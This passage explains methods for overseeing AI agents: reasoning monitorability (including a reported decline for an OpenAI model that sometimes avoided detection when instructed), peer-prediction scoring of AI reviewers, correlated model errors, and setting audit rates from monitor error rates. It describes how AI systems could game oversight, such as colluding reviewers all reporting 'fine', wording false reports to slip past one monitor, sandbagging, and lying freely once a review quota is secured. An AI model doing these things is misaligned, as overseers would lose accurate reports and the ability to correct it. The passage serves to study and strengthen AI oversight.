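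Noise can distort these measurements. In some of OpenAI's tests, researchers run each problem 30 times with a prompt that may change the model's behaviour and 30 times without it, and the monitor has to spot the change. During one training run, monitorability seemed to fall on a test of deliberate underperformance, but Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose. The test was marking the monitor down for not flagging ordinary mistakes. They now use some of each problem's runs to select problems where the behaviour changed, and the rest to score the monitor. After this correction, the later stages of training had too few valid problems to give a result.

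Barak and colleagues used the same measure to compare reasoning with confessions. In many tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, though confessions helped in some cases. Some of these tests asked whether a hint or a bias had influenced the model, which isn't the kind of wrongdoing that confession training covers. Reasoning can also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. Confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning, which could matter if future reasoning becomes harder to read.

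### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

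OpenAI said in April that it aims to avoid strong direct pressure on reasoning. If it followed that policy with Astra, the policy isn't enough to preserve monitorability. The model's design may also have made its reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass information through the same layers several times before writing a word, so less of the reasoning has to appear as text. The safety experts in the article were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

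Lower monitorability also makes a drop in flags harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks and the monitor catches 80% of those cases, the monitor flags 1.6% of tasks. If a second model misbehaved just as often but the monitor caught only 40% of cases, it would flag 0.8%. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, but to the extent that the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, we can't tell from the flags alone whether Astra misbehaved less or its misbehaviour was harder to detect.

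In November 2026, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, access to models, training records and monitoring systems for a four-month assessment. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one claim Apollo will examine is that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable.

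## Comparing several reports when the truth is unavailable

A monitor needs something to compare a report with, such as a test result, a log or the model's reasoning, but sometimes the overseer has none of these. If no test covers a fault in the database repair and no judge understands the code well enough to find it, the overseer can still ask several AI systems to review the repair separately. *Peer prediction* rewards each reviewer according to how its report relates statistically to the other reports on the same repair.

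### Two reviewers with noisy impressions

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the method for people who rate products, but their numerical example also works for two AI reviewers. Half of all repairs are sound. A sound repair looks fine to a reviewer 85% of the time, and a faulty one looks fine 45% of the time, so overall a repair looks fine 65% of the time. The reviewers' errors are independent.

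The overseer might simply pay the reviewers for agreeing. Suppose the repair looks faulty to the first reviewer. The chance that it looks fine to the second is

(½ × 0.15 × 0.85 + ½ × 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.35 = 0.54.

The first reviewer would match an honest colleague 54% of the time if it said "fine" but only 46% if it said "faulty", so it would hide its bad impression.

Miller and colleagues instead treat each report as a forecast of the other. The overseer uses the first report to work out how likely each possible second report is, then scores the first report by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the second report it actually receives. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule.

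| First reviewer says | Payment if the second says "fine" | Payment if the second says "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| "Fine" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| "Faulty" | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.77 |

If the repair looks faulty to the first reviewer, its expected score is −0.69 for reporting "faulty" and −0.76 for reporting "fine". If the repair looks fine, its expected score is −0.60 for reporting "fine" and −0.67 for reporting "faulty". Honesty is therefore the best response to an honest colleague, so honest reporting is an equilibrium.

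Larger payments can also give the reviewers a reason to look. A reviewer's expected payment is about 0.024 lower if it says "fine" without looking than if it looks and reports honestly. If looking takes effort equivalent to a payment of 0.1, the overseer has to multiply all the payments by more than four.

But the game has other equilibria. If both reviewers always say "fine", each gets −0.34, and a reviewer who switched to "faulty" would get −0.62. Neither has to look at the code, and both do better than honest reviewers, who average −0.63.

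The overseer also has to know all the probabilities in the example. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids this requirement by using respondents' predictions of one another's answers. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If reviewers expect 30% of the group to say "faulty" and 40% do, "faulty" scores well even though most reviewers said "fine". However, the original proof assumes an infinite number of respondents.

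### Paying for shared information

When there are many similar repairs, the overseer can compare how often two reviewers agree about the same repair with how often their reports on different repairs happen to match.

| First reviewer (the second is honest unless stated) | Agreement on the same repair | Agreement on different repairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 62.5% | 54.5% | 8 points |
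| Hides half of its bad impressions | 63.75% | 59.75% | 4 points |
| Always says "fine" | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Always says "fine", as does the second | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Plain agreement rises as the reports get worse, while the difference falls.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, give the general reason. They pay each reporter the *mutual information* between its report and a colleague's, which measures how much one report reveals about the other. For reports X and Y, the standard version is

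I(X; Y) = the sum over all x and y of Pr(x, y) × log[Pr(x, y) / (Pr(x) × Pr(y))].

It is zero if the reports are independent. Let X now be what the first reviewer observed, and let s be any rule for turning X into a report, including a rule that involves chance. The *data processing inequality* states that

I(s(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

A rule that uses only X can lose some of the information X contains about Y, but it can't add any. Distorting the report therefore can't raise the score, whatever the second reviewer does. This is stronger than the result of Miller and colleagues, where honesty was the best strategy only if the other reviewer was also honest.

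The ideal score depends on the full joint distribution of the reports, which the overseer has to estimate. Kong and Schoenebeck assume an unlimited supply of similar questions. They also show that reviewers that consistently swap "fine" and "faulty" score the same as honest ones, because the swap preserves all the information, and that no scoring method that lacks prior knowledge of the signals can rule this out in general. A few repairs with known faults would expose the swap. If the second reviewer's reports carry no information, every report by the first scores zero, so a reviewer will make the effort to look only if it expects enough others to do so.

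### A critic instead of a judge

Counting agreements doesn't work for long texts, which almost never match exactly. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask a language model, the critic, whether two responses come from the same source, such as the same news article. Their score is the critic's Youden's J, which is the share of same-source pairs it recognises plus the share of different-source pairs it recognises, minus 1. The score gives a lower bound on a form of mutual information based on *total variation distance*, the measure behind the 8 points in the reviewers' example.

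Tests of the score covered two translation tasks, seven summarisation tasks and one task of reviewing scientific papers. GPT-4o-mini wrote responses under about 30 instructions per task, some to work faithfully or change the style, and others to introduce distortions or make minimal effort. The same model then served as the critic and, for comparison, as an ordinary judge that picks the better of two responses.

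| | Critic | Judge that sees the source | Judge that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks where good-faith responses scored clearly higher | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| AUROC after surface changes to the text | 0.71–0.76 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.46–0.51 |

"Clearly" means by more than half a standard deviation. The surface changes, such as flipping the case of every fifth letter or adding padding, did not change the meaning. The AUROC in that test measures the separation between pairs of faithful responses and pairs that include a bad one.

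The judge without the source sometimes preferred the bad work, scoring reviews that misdescribed a paper's methods at 0.91 and the real reviewers' reports at 0.38. The judge with the source was more competitive with the critic. It separated good from bad responses more widely than the critic did in two of the ten tasks, and in both tasks that Robertson and Koyejo repeated with Llama-3.3-70B as critic and judge. On the reviews of scientific papers, the critic's AUROC without any surface changes was 0.54, barely better than chance.

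The score was also less reliable for human-written text. For news articles, human-written summaries scored 0.64, barely above summaries with an invented conspiracy theory (0.62), while the model's faithful summaries scored 0.70. Low-effort reviews of papers scored 0.89, higher than the real reviewers' 0.82. GPT-4o-mini had written most of the responses in the comparison, so the score may partly reward responses for resembling GPT-4o-mini's. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the score measures shared information rather than correctness. They did not test an agent that adds details from the source just to increase its overlap with other responses.

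### Using peer prediction in training

Robertson and Koyejo only scored responses. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, also trained a model on such scores. A small language model, the "expert", predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing another's. The participant whose answer served as the hint earns

log Pr(other answer | hint) − log Pr(other answer),

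which averages to the mutual information if the expert's probabilities are right.

The researchers first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the trained model's size. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge recovered less.

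A weak expert may even be an advantage. Qiu and colleagues compare it to a juror who can't work out the case alone and depends on an informant, so a misleading informant does more damage and receives less reward. With an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, compared with −0.02 for a judge of the same size. At 7 billion parameters the judge did better, with a correlation of 0.24 compared with −0.16 for peer prediction.

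When an honest and a deceptive version of the same model answered the same question, the honest version scored higher between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the models. Average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

In theory, honest answers form the equilibrium with the highest reward if everyone starts from the same beliefs about how answers are related. If beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the pool of participants and experts is large and varied. But the first result also treats the expert as a player that adapts to what participants do. Suppose the two reviewers in the example always say "fine". An expert that has learned this predicts "fine" without a hint, so both reviewers get zero. If the expert still expects honest reports, each reviewer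 gets ln(0.71/0.65), or about 0.09, which is six times the average of 0.015 for honest reviewers. Qiu and colleagues didn't train their experts, so nothing in the experiments forced the experts to adapt.

In tests with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one copy deceived, but higher when two or three did. Results were better with a much smaller expert, though they were mixed when three of the four copies deceived.

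### Several biased advisers

Comparing reports can also help an overseer who can't pay for them. In Crawford and Sobel's game, a single biased sender reveals only which of a few intervals contains the state. If two senders observe the state perfectly, the receiver can threaten to take an action that both dislike whenever their reports differ. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, point out that this threat fails once the senders can make mistakes, because even honest reports sometimes differ.

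In their solution, the receiver divides the range of states into cells and labels each with two digits. One sender reports the first digit and the other reports the second. Neighbouring cells share no digit, so a sender who changes one digit moves the receiver's action a long way.

With three digits, the nine cells could be labeled, in order, 11, 22, 33, 12, 23, 31, 13, 21, 32. The same pattern with ten digits gives 100 cells, and any two cells with the same first digit or the same second digit are at least nine apart. If states run from 0 to 100 and each sender wants an action 1 above the state, a false digit moves the action by at least 9, so no sender gains by reporting one. The receiver learns the state to within half a unit. A single sender with the same bias could reveal only which of at most seven intervals contains the state.

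If each sender has a 1% chance of seeing a random state instead of the true one, both see the true state about 98% of the time. Ambrus and Lu prove that as such errors become rarer, the outcome can come arbitrarily close to full revelation, provided that the range of states is large compared with the biases. Small errors in every observation are harder to handle. A sender whose observation falls near the edge of a cell can't tell which cell the other sender's observation falls in, and may have reason to deviate. Ambrus and Lu address that case with an impartial mediator or a second round of messages.

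The digits protect the receiver only from a sender who deviates alone. If two senders with the same bias could coordinate, they would choose both digits and report a higher cell. Copies of one model are likely to have the same bias.

### Errors that models share

AI reporters are also less independent than the reviewers in the example. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

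| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities, so peer comparison may become less reliable as models improve. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. Two models from Google and Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

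Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from different questions, so the comparison is inexact.

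The way an overseer collects answers can also cause correlated errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that one model's errors were correlated across questions when all the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, but found no detectable correlation when the answers were drawn independently. An overseer should therefore draw each answer independently, since mutual-information scores rely on many separate questions.

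### What remains of the guarantee

Shared errors alone don't make honesty a worse policy. Suppose the two reviewers are identical copies that always get the same impression of a repair. Each is still right only 70% of the time, but their honest reports now agree on every repair, and the difference in agreement rises from 8 points to 45.5. Hiding an impression would still lower that difference. However, an overseer who relied on the score would greatly overestimate how often the reports are correct.

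Honesty becomes a worse policy when a reviewer knows more than its report can express. Suppose one reviewer spots a timing fault that it expects all the others to miss. If it can say only "fine" or "faulty", saying "fine" gives the overseer more information about the other reports. This is the kind of learnable mistake that Friedl and colleagues described, with the other reviewers in place of the judge. In a longer report, the reviewer could describe both the fault and why the others would miss it. Qiu and colleagues expect better-informed participants to earn more for this reason, but the longer report helps only if the expert can use the explanation.

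Reviewers may also share an observation unrelated to quality. Suppose half of all repairs are short, length is unrelated to quality, and both reviewers say "fine" for short repairs but not for long ones. They agree on every repair and on half of the mismatched pairs, a difference of 50 points, compared with 8 points for honest reviewers with independent errors. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because each reviewer observed both length and quality, and an honest verdict on quality discards the length.

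If one reviewer switches to reporting on length while the other stays honest, the one that switches earns nothing, so honesty is still an equilibrium. But if the other reviewer reports on length in a fraction δ of cases, reporting on length earns 50δ points and reporting on quality earns 8(1 − δ). Reporting on length therefore earns more once δ exceeds about 14%. Separate reviewers would have to drift that far together by chance or agreement, but copies of one model would all pick up the habit at once.

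## Setting audit rates from measured error rates

Peer comparison is meant for reports that nobody can check. Where tests and logs exist, an overseer can set an audit rate from the condition q × J × D > G. The examples so far assume the overseer knows that the monitor flags 80% of false reports and 10% of honest ones, but in practice the overseer has to estimate both rates.

### Measuring the monitor

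Suppose the overseer runs the monitor on 100 planted false reports and 100 reports it knows to be honest. For the false ones, it takes repairs that failed their tests and has a model write claims of success. For the honest ones, it takes admissions of failure that the logs confirm. The monitor flags 80 of the false reports and 10 of the honest ones, so the estimate of J is 0.7. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

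√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.05.

The true J could be lower than 0.7. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 0.62. With a penalty of 5 and a gain of 1, the required audit probability rises from 0.29 to 1/(0.62 × 5), or about 0.32.

| Reports of each kind | Standard error | Lower bound on J | Audit probability must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
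| 100 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

So with a small test set, the overseer has to run some extra audits, but the design still works. These rates are minimums, since an AI system learns slowly in training when the advantage for honesty is barely above zero. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) also uses a bound instead of an exact figure. In its model, a weak and possibly biased monitor sets the rewards of a stronger AI system, and the human designer only needs to know how large the monitor's bias could be.

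The planted reports should include every kind of false claim the overseer can think of, and the overseer should estimate J separately for each kind. If the monitor flags 30 of 100 persuasive false claims, for example, J for those claims is 0.2, with a lower bound of 0.11. No audit rate is then high enough at a penalty of 5. Even if the overseer audited every report, the penalty would have to be above 9.

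Labeling new kinds of lie is more useful than fine-tuning the mix of false and honest reports. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adjusts a similar mix to narrow the confidence interval for a model's accuracy. For J in this example, the best split of 200 reports is 114 false and 86 honest, which lowers the standard error only from 0.0500 to 0.0495.

### Adding a second monitor

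The overseer could add a second monitor with the same error rates and flag a report when either monitor does. If their errors are independent, both miss a false report only 4% of the time, so the TPR rises to 0.96. Both pass an honest report 81% of the time, so the FPR rises to 0.19. J is then 0.77, and the audit threshold falls to 0.26. If the two monitors always make the same errors, J stays at 0.7.

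Monitors built from language models fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

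9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

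If the coding agent's two monitors had misses that correlated at 0.39, and false alarms that did too, their joint J would be about 0.74. The second monitor would then add about 0.04 to J, compared with 0.07 if the errors were independent.

### Counting false accusations

J alone doesn't determine what share of flags are correct, because that also depends on how common false reports are. Suppose the overseer audits 1,000 reports with the original monitor, and 5% of them are false. The monitor flags 40 of the 50 false reports and 95 of the 950 honest ones, so only 40 of 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. If deterrence works and the share of false reports falls to 1%, only about 7% of flags will be correct.

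In training, the overseer can still deduct 5 units for each flag. How well this deters lying depends on how much more often false reports are flagged than honest ones, and that difference stays the same however rare lies are. At an audit rate of 0.32, an honest report loses 0.16 units on average. But a 30% chance that a flagged report is false is a poor reason to do something hard to reverse, such as discarding a repair or withdrawing a model from use.

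It helps if the overseer sends flagged reports to the second monitor and penalizes only those that both monitors flag. The table assumes independent errors.

| Rule for a penalty | TPR | FPR | J | Audit probability must exceed | Correct penalties if 5% of reports are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor flags the report | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 30% |
| Either monitor flags it | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 21% |
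| Both monitors flag it | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 77% |

Requiring both flags makes most penalties correct and raises the audit threshold only slightly. The second monitor has to read just 13.5% of the audited reports. However, shared errors weaken this rule much more than they reduce J. With a correlation of 0.39, the share of correct penalties drops from 77% to 45%.

The overseer could also let the agent appeal by pointing to evidence in the log. Suppose appeals overturn 80% of wrong flags and 10% of correct ones. The TPR becomes 0.72 and the FPR 0.02, so J is still 0.70, but 65% of the remaining penalties are correct. If appeals overturned 20% of correct flags instead, J would fall to 0.62. Because this monitor flags a false report eight times as often as an honest one, appeals raise J only if they overturn wrong flags at more than eight times the rate for correct ones. An appeal is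 also another report from the same agent, which may have learned to write persuasively.

### Estimating how often the system lies

The overall flag rate also contains information about how common lies are. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. In the terms used here, it is

share of false reports = (flag rate − FPR) / J.

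In the example, this gives (0.135 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.05, the correct rate. But the estimate is sensitive to errors in the FPR, which the overseer measured on 100 honest reports, with a standard error of 0.03. At the same flag rate, a true FPR of 0.13 would imply that under 1% of reports were false, and a true FPR of 0.07 would imply about 9%.

With very few labels, the correction can give absurd results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to systems that recommend items missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. According to the paper, the labelling form also showed the judge's verdict, which can bias human labels towards it. An overseer who measures J should hide the monitor's verdict from the people labelling the reports.

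### Pooling reports from one system

A single flag is weak evidence, but many audited reports from one model can show whether it lies regularly. A system that never lies draws flags on 10% of its audited reports. One that lies in a tenth of them draws flags on

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%.

Suppose the overseer wants at most a 5% chance of accusing the honest system and a 90% chance of catching the other. The usual formula for comparing a flag rate with a known standard gives

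[(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 1.282 × √(0.17 × 0.83)) / 0.07]² ≈ 194 audited reports.

At an audit rate of 0.32, that takes about 600 reports. The honest system would draw about 19 flags and the lying one about 33, and the overseer would treat 27 or more flags as a failure. If the lies were rarer, the overseer would need far more audits to detect them.

| Share of reports that are lies | Flag rate | Audited reports needed |
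|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 56 |
| 10% | 17% | 194 |
| 5% | 13.5% | 709 |
| 1% | 10.7% | About 16,000 |

These figures assume that the overseer knows the FPR exactly. If the true rate is 0.13 instead of 0.10, a system that never lies fails the 194-report test about 40% of the time. Pooling therefore needs a better estimate of the FPR than setting an audit rate does. If the estimate comes from 1,000 reports known to be honest and is one standard error too low, the chance of a false accusation rises only to about 11%. The calculation also assumes that flags are independent. If one harmless habit of phrasing repeatedly triggers the monitor, 194 reports provide much less evidence than the calculation assumes.

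### Reviews in repeated games

Economists have studied similar tests in ongoing relationships. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) models an employer who can't see how hard an agent works, only whether each task succeeds, which also depends on luck. Under Radner's *review strategy*, the employer pays a fixed wage for R periods and then counts the successes. If the agent has met a quota, a new review begins. Otherwise, the next review is delayed by a penalty phase, in which both sides return to the less efficient arrangement they would choose if they dealt with each other only once.

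The quota is the number of successes expected from proper effort, minus a margin for bad luck. Radner makes the margin grow faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R. Chance variation grows only as the square root of R, so the margin outgrows it and a conscientious agent almost never fails a long review. The margin also shrinks as a share of R, which leaves proportionally less room for shirking.

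The same idea works with flags. An overseer who expects 100 flags from an honest system in 1,000 audited reports might allow up to 130. An honest system would then fail only if its count were more than three standard deviations above the expected number, but a system that lied in 4% of its reports would usually pass. With a million audited reports and a margin of 3,000 flags, an honest system would fail only if its count were more than ten standard deviations too high, and a system could expect to pass only if it lied in about 0.4% of its reports or fewer.

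Radner proves that such reviews can bring both sides close to an efficient outcome if both are patient enough. It is less clear how much the reviews themselves contribute. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) compare similar strategies, based on evidence that the principal keeps private, with simpler equilibria based on public signals. Under their conditions, the inefficiency shrinks at the same basic rate in both cases as patience increases, so they describe the gains from using private evidence as small.

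Reviews also give an agent no reason to keep working once it has met the quota or can no longer reach it, as Radner points out. Suppose the coding agent has drawn only 12 flags after 180 of the 194 audits. Even if the monitor flags all of the last 14 reports, the total is 26, so the agent can lie in every one and still pass. An agent with no record of earlier verdicts couldn't exploit this, but one that keeps notes between tasks might. Radner suggests longer penalties for larger shortfalls and a share of the proceeds for exceeding the quota. A fixed penalty for each flag avoids the problem altogether, because the penalty for the next flag doesn't depend on earlier results. An overseer could keep that penalty in training and use pooled tests only for decisions about the model as a whole.

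Repeated reviews also raise the risk of failing an honest system. If it has a 5% chance of failing each review, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one of twenty. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study players who test each other's conduct and punish permanently once the evidence is strong enough. One of their tests runs continuously and keeps the chance of ever punishing an honest player below a fixed limit, but it is guaranteed to deter only players who cheat at a constant rate. Another version tests separate batches and deters cheating that varies over time, but it loses the overall limit on false punishment. An overseer faces the same choice, and the batch version is more attractive if the agent can time its lies.

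### Punishing when nobody has cheated

An overseer who forgives failed reviews because most are bad luck can undo the deterrent. Green and Porter (1984) explain why in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. In their model, firms in a cartel agree to limit output to keep prices high. No firm can see how much the others produce, and the market price depends on demand as well as output. When the price falls below a trigger level, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed time.

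In equilibrium no firm cheats, so each of these price wars follows a drop in demand. The firms know this but compete anyway, because if they ignored low prices on the grounds that no firm had ever cheated, each could gain by producing more.

Similarly, once a system rarely lies, nearly every flag is a false alarm. But if the overseer cancelled penalties for that reason, the system would again benefit from lying. The overseer should therefore decide appeals on evidence about the particular report, such as a log entry that supports it, rather than on the system's usual honesty.

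### When measured rates stop being valid

Planted lies may be easier to catch than real ones. A model that writes false claims on request may use a recognisable style, and it hasn't learned from training which claims get past the monitor. Detectors also tend to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that this is especially so when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. If the monitor catches 80% of planted lies but only 50% of real ones, the real J is 0.4 and the audit threshold is 0.5. If the overseer audits only 32% of reports, false claims would then earn an average of 0.36 more units of reward than honest ones.

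Instead of planting cases, the overseer could thoroughly investigate a random sample of ordinary reports, including those the monitor passed. Real lies are rare, so finding many of them takes a large sample. If 5% of reports are false, finding 100 lies takes about 2,000 investigations. A sample of 400 is still a useful check because the overseer would expect to find about 20 lies, enough to notice if the monitor had missed half of them instead of a fifth.

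J also has to be measured again after training, since it depends on the model being checked. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), language models judged whether other models' exam answers were correct. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In mathematics, its values were much closer, at 0.67 and 0.64. The judge was a Gemma model, but a judge from another company showed a similar gap in biology.

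An overseer who measured a J of 0.53 and applied it to the other model would audit 38% of reports, but no audit rate would be enough for that model at a penalty of 5. Fiedler compared two different models, not one model before and after training. Training against the monitor could cause a larger change, because it rewards false reports that the monitor misses. The new test set should include both false reports in the trained model's style and new honest reports, since the FPR can change too.

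### Collecting evidence and acting on it

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) distinguishes the evidence a monitor can produce from how a designer uses it to set later rewards and permissions. The paper proves that a more informative monitor can't make the designer worse off, provided that the designer can ignore results without penalty and commits in advance to how it will use them. The designer could always degrade the better evidence to match the old evidence and then follow the old policy.

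The commitment matters, as the carrier-pigeon game shows. The receiver did worse with a perfectly reliable messenger than with an unreliable one because he couldn't promise not to act on what he learned.

Tian also shows that using all the evidence may not be the best policy. In his example, a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and the designer gains 1 whenever the agent invests in it. If the designer reveals everything the monitor finds, the agent invests half the time. Like Ederer and Min's seller, the designer does better by recommending every good project and as many bad ones as the agent will tolerate. More generally, evidence affects behaviour now if it will determine what is permitted later, as with confessions that could stop a developer from deploying code.

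For the coding agent, the overseer could run both monitors but let only one affect the reward, keeping the other in reserve. The audit threshold would then be 0.29 instead of 0.26, which requires about three extra audits per hundred reports. The overseer could use the reserve monitor to check whether a drop in flags means that the agent is lying less. Suppose 5% of reports are still false after training, but the agent has learned to word them so that the first monitor flags them no more often than honest ones. That monitor's flag rate falls from 13.5% to 10%, just as it would if the agent had stopped lying. The reserve monitor would still flag 13.5%, unless it shares the weakness that the agent has learned to exploit. About 700 audited reports would be enough to tell the two cases apart.
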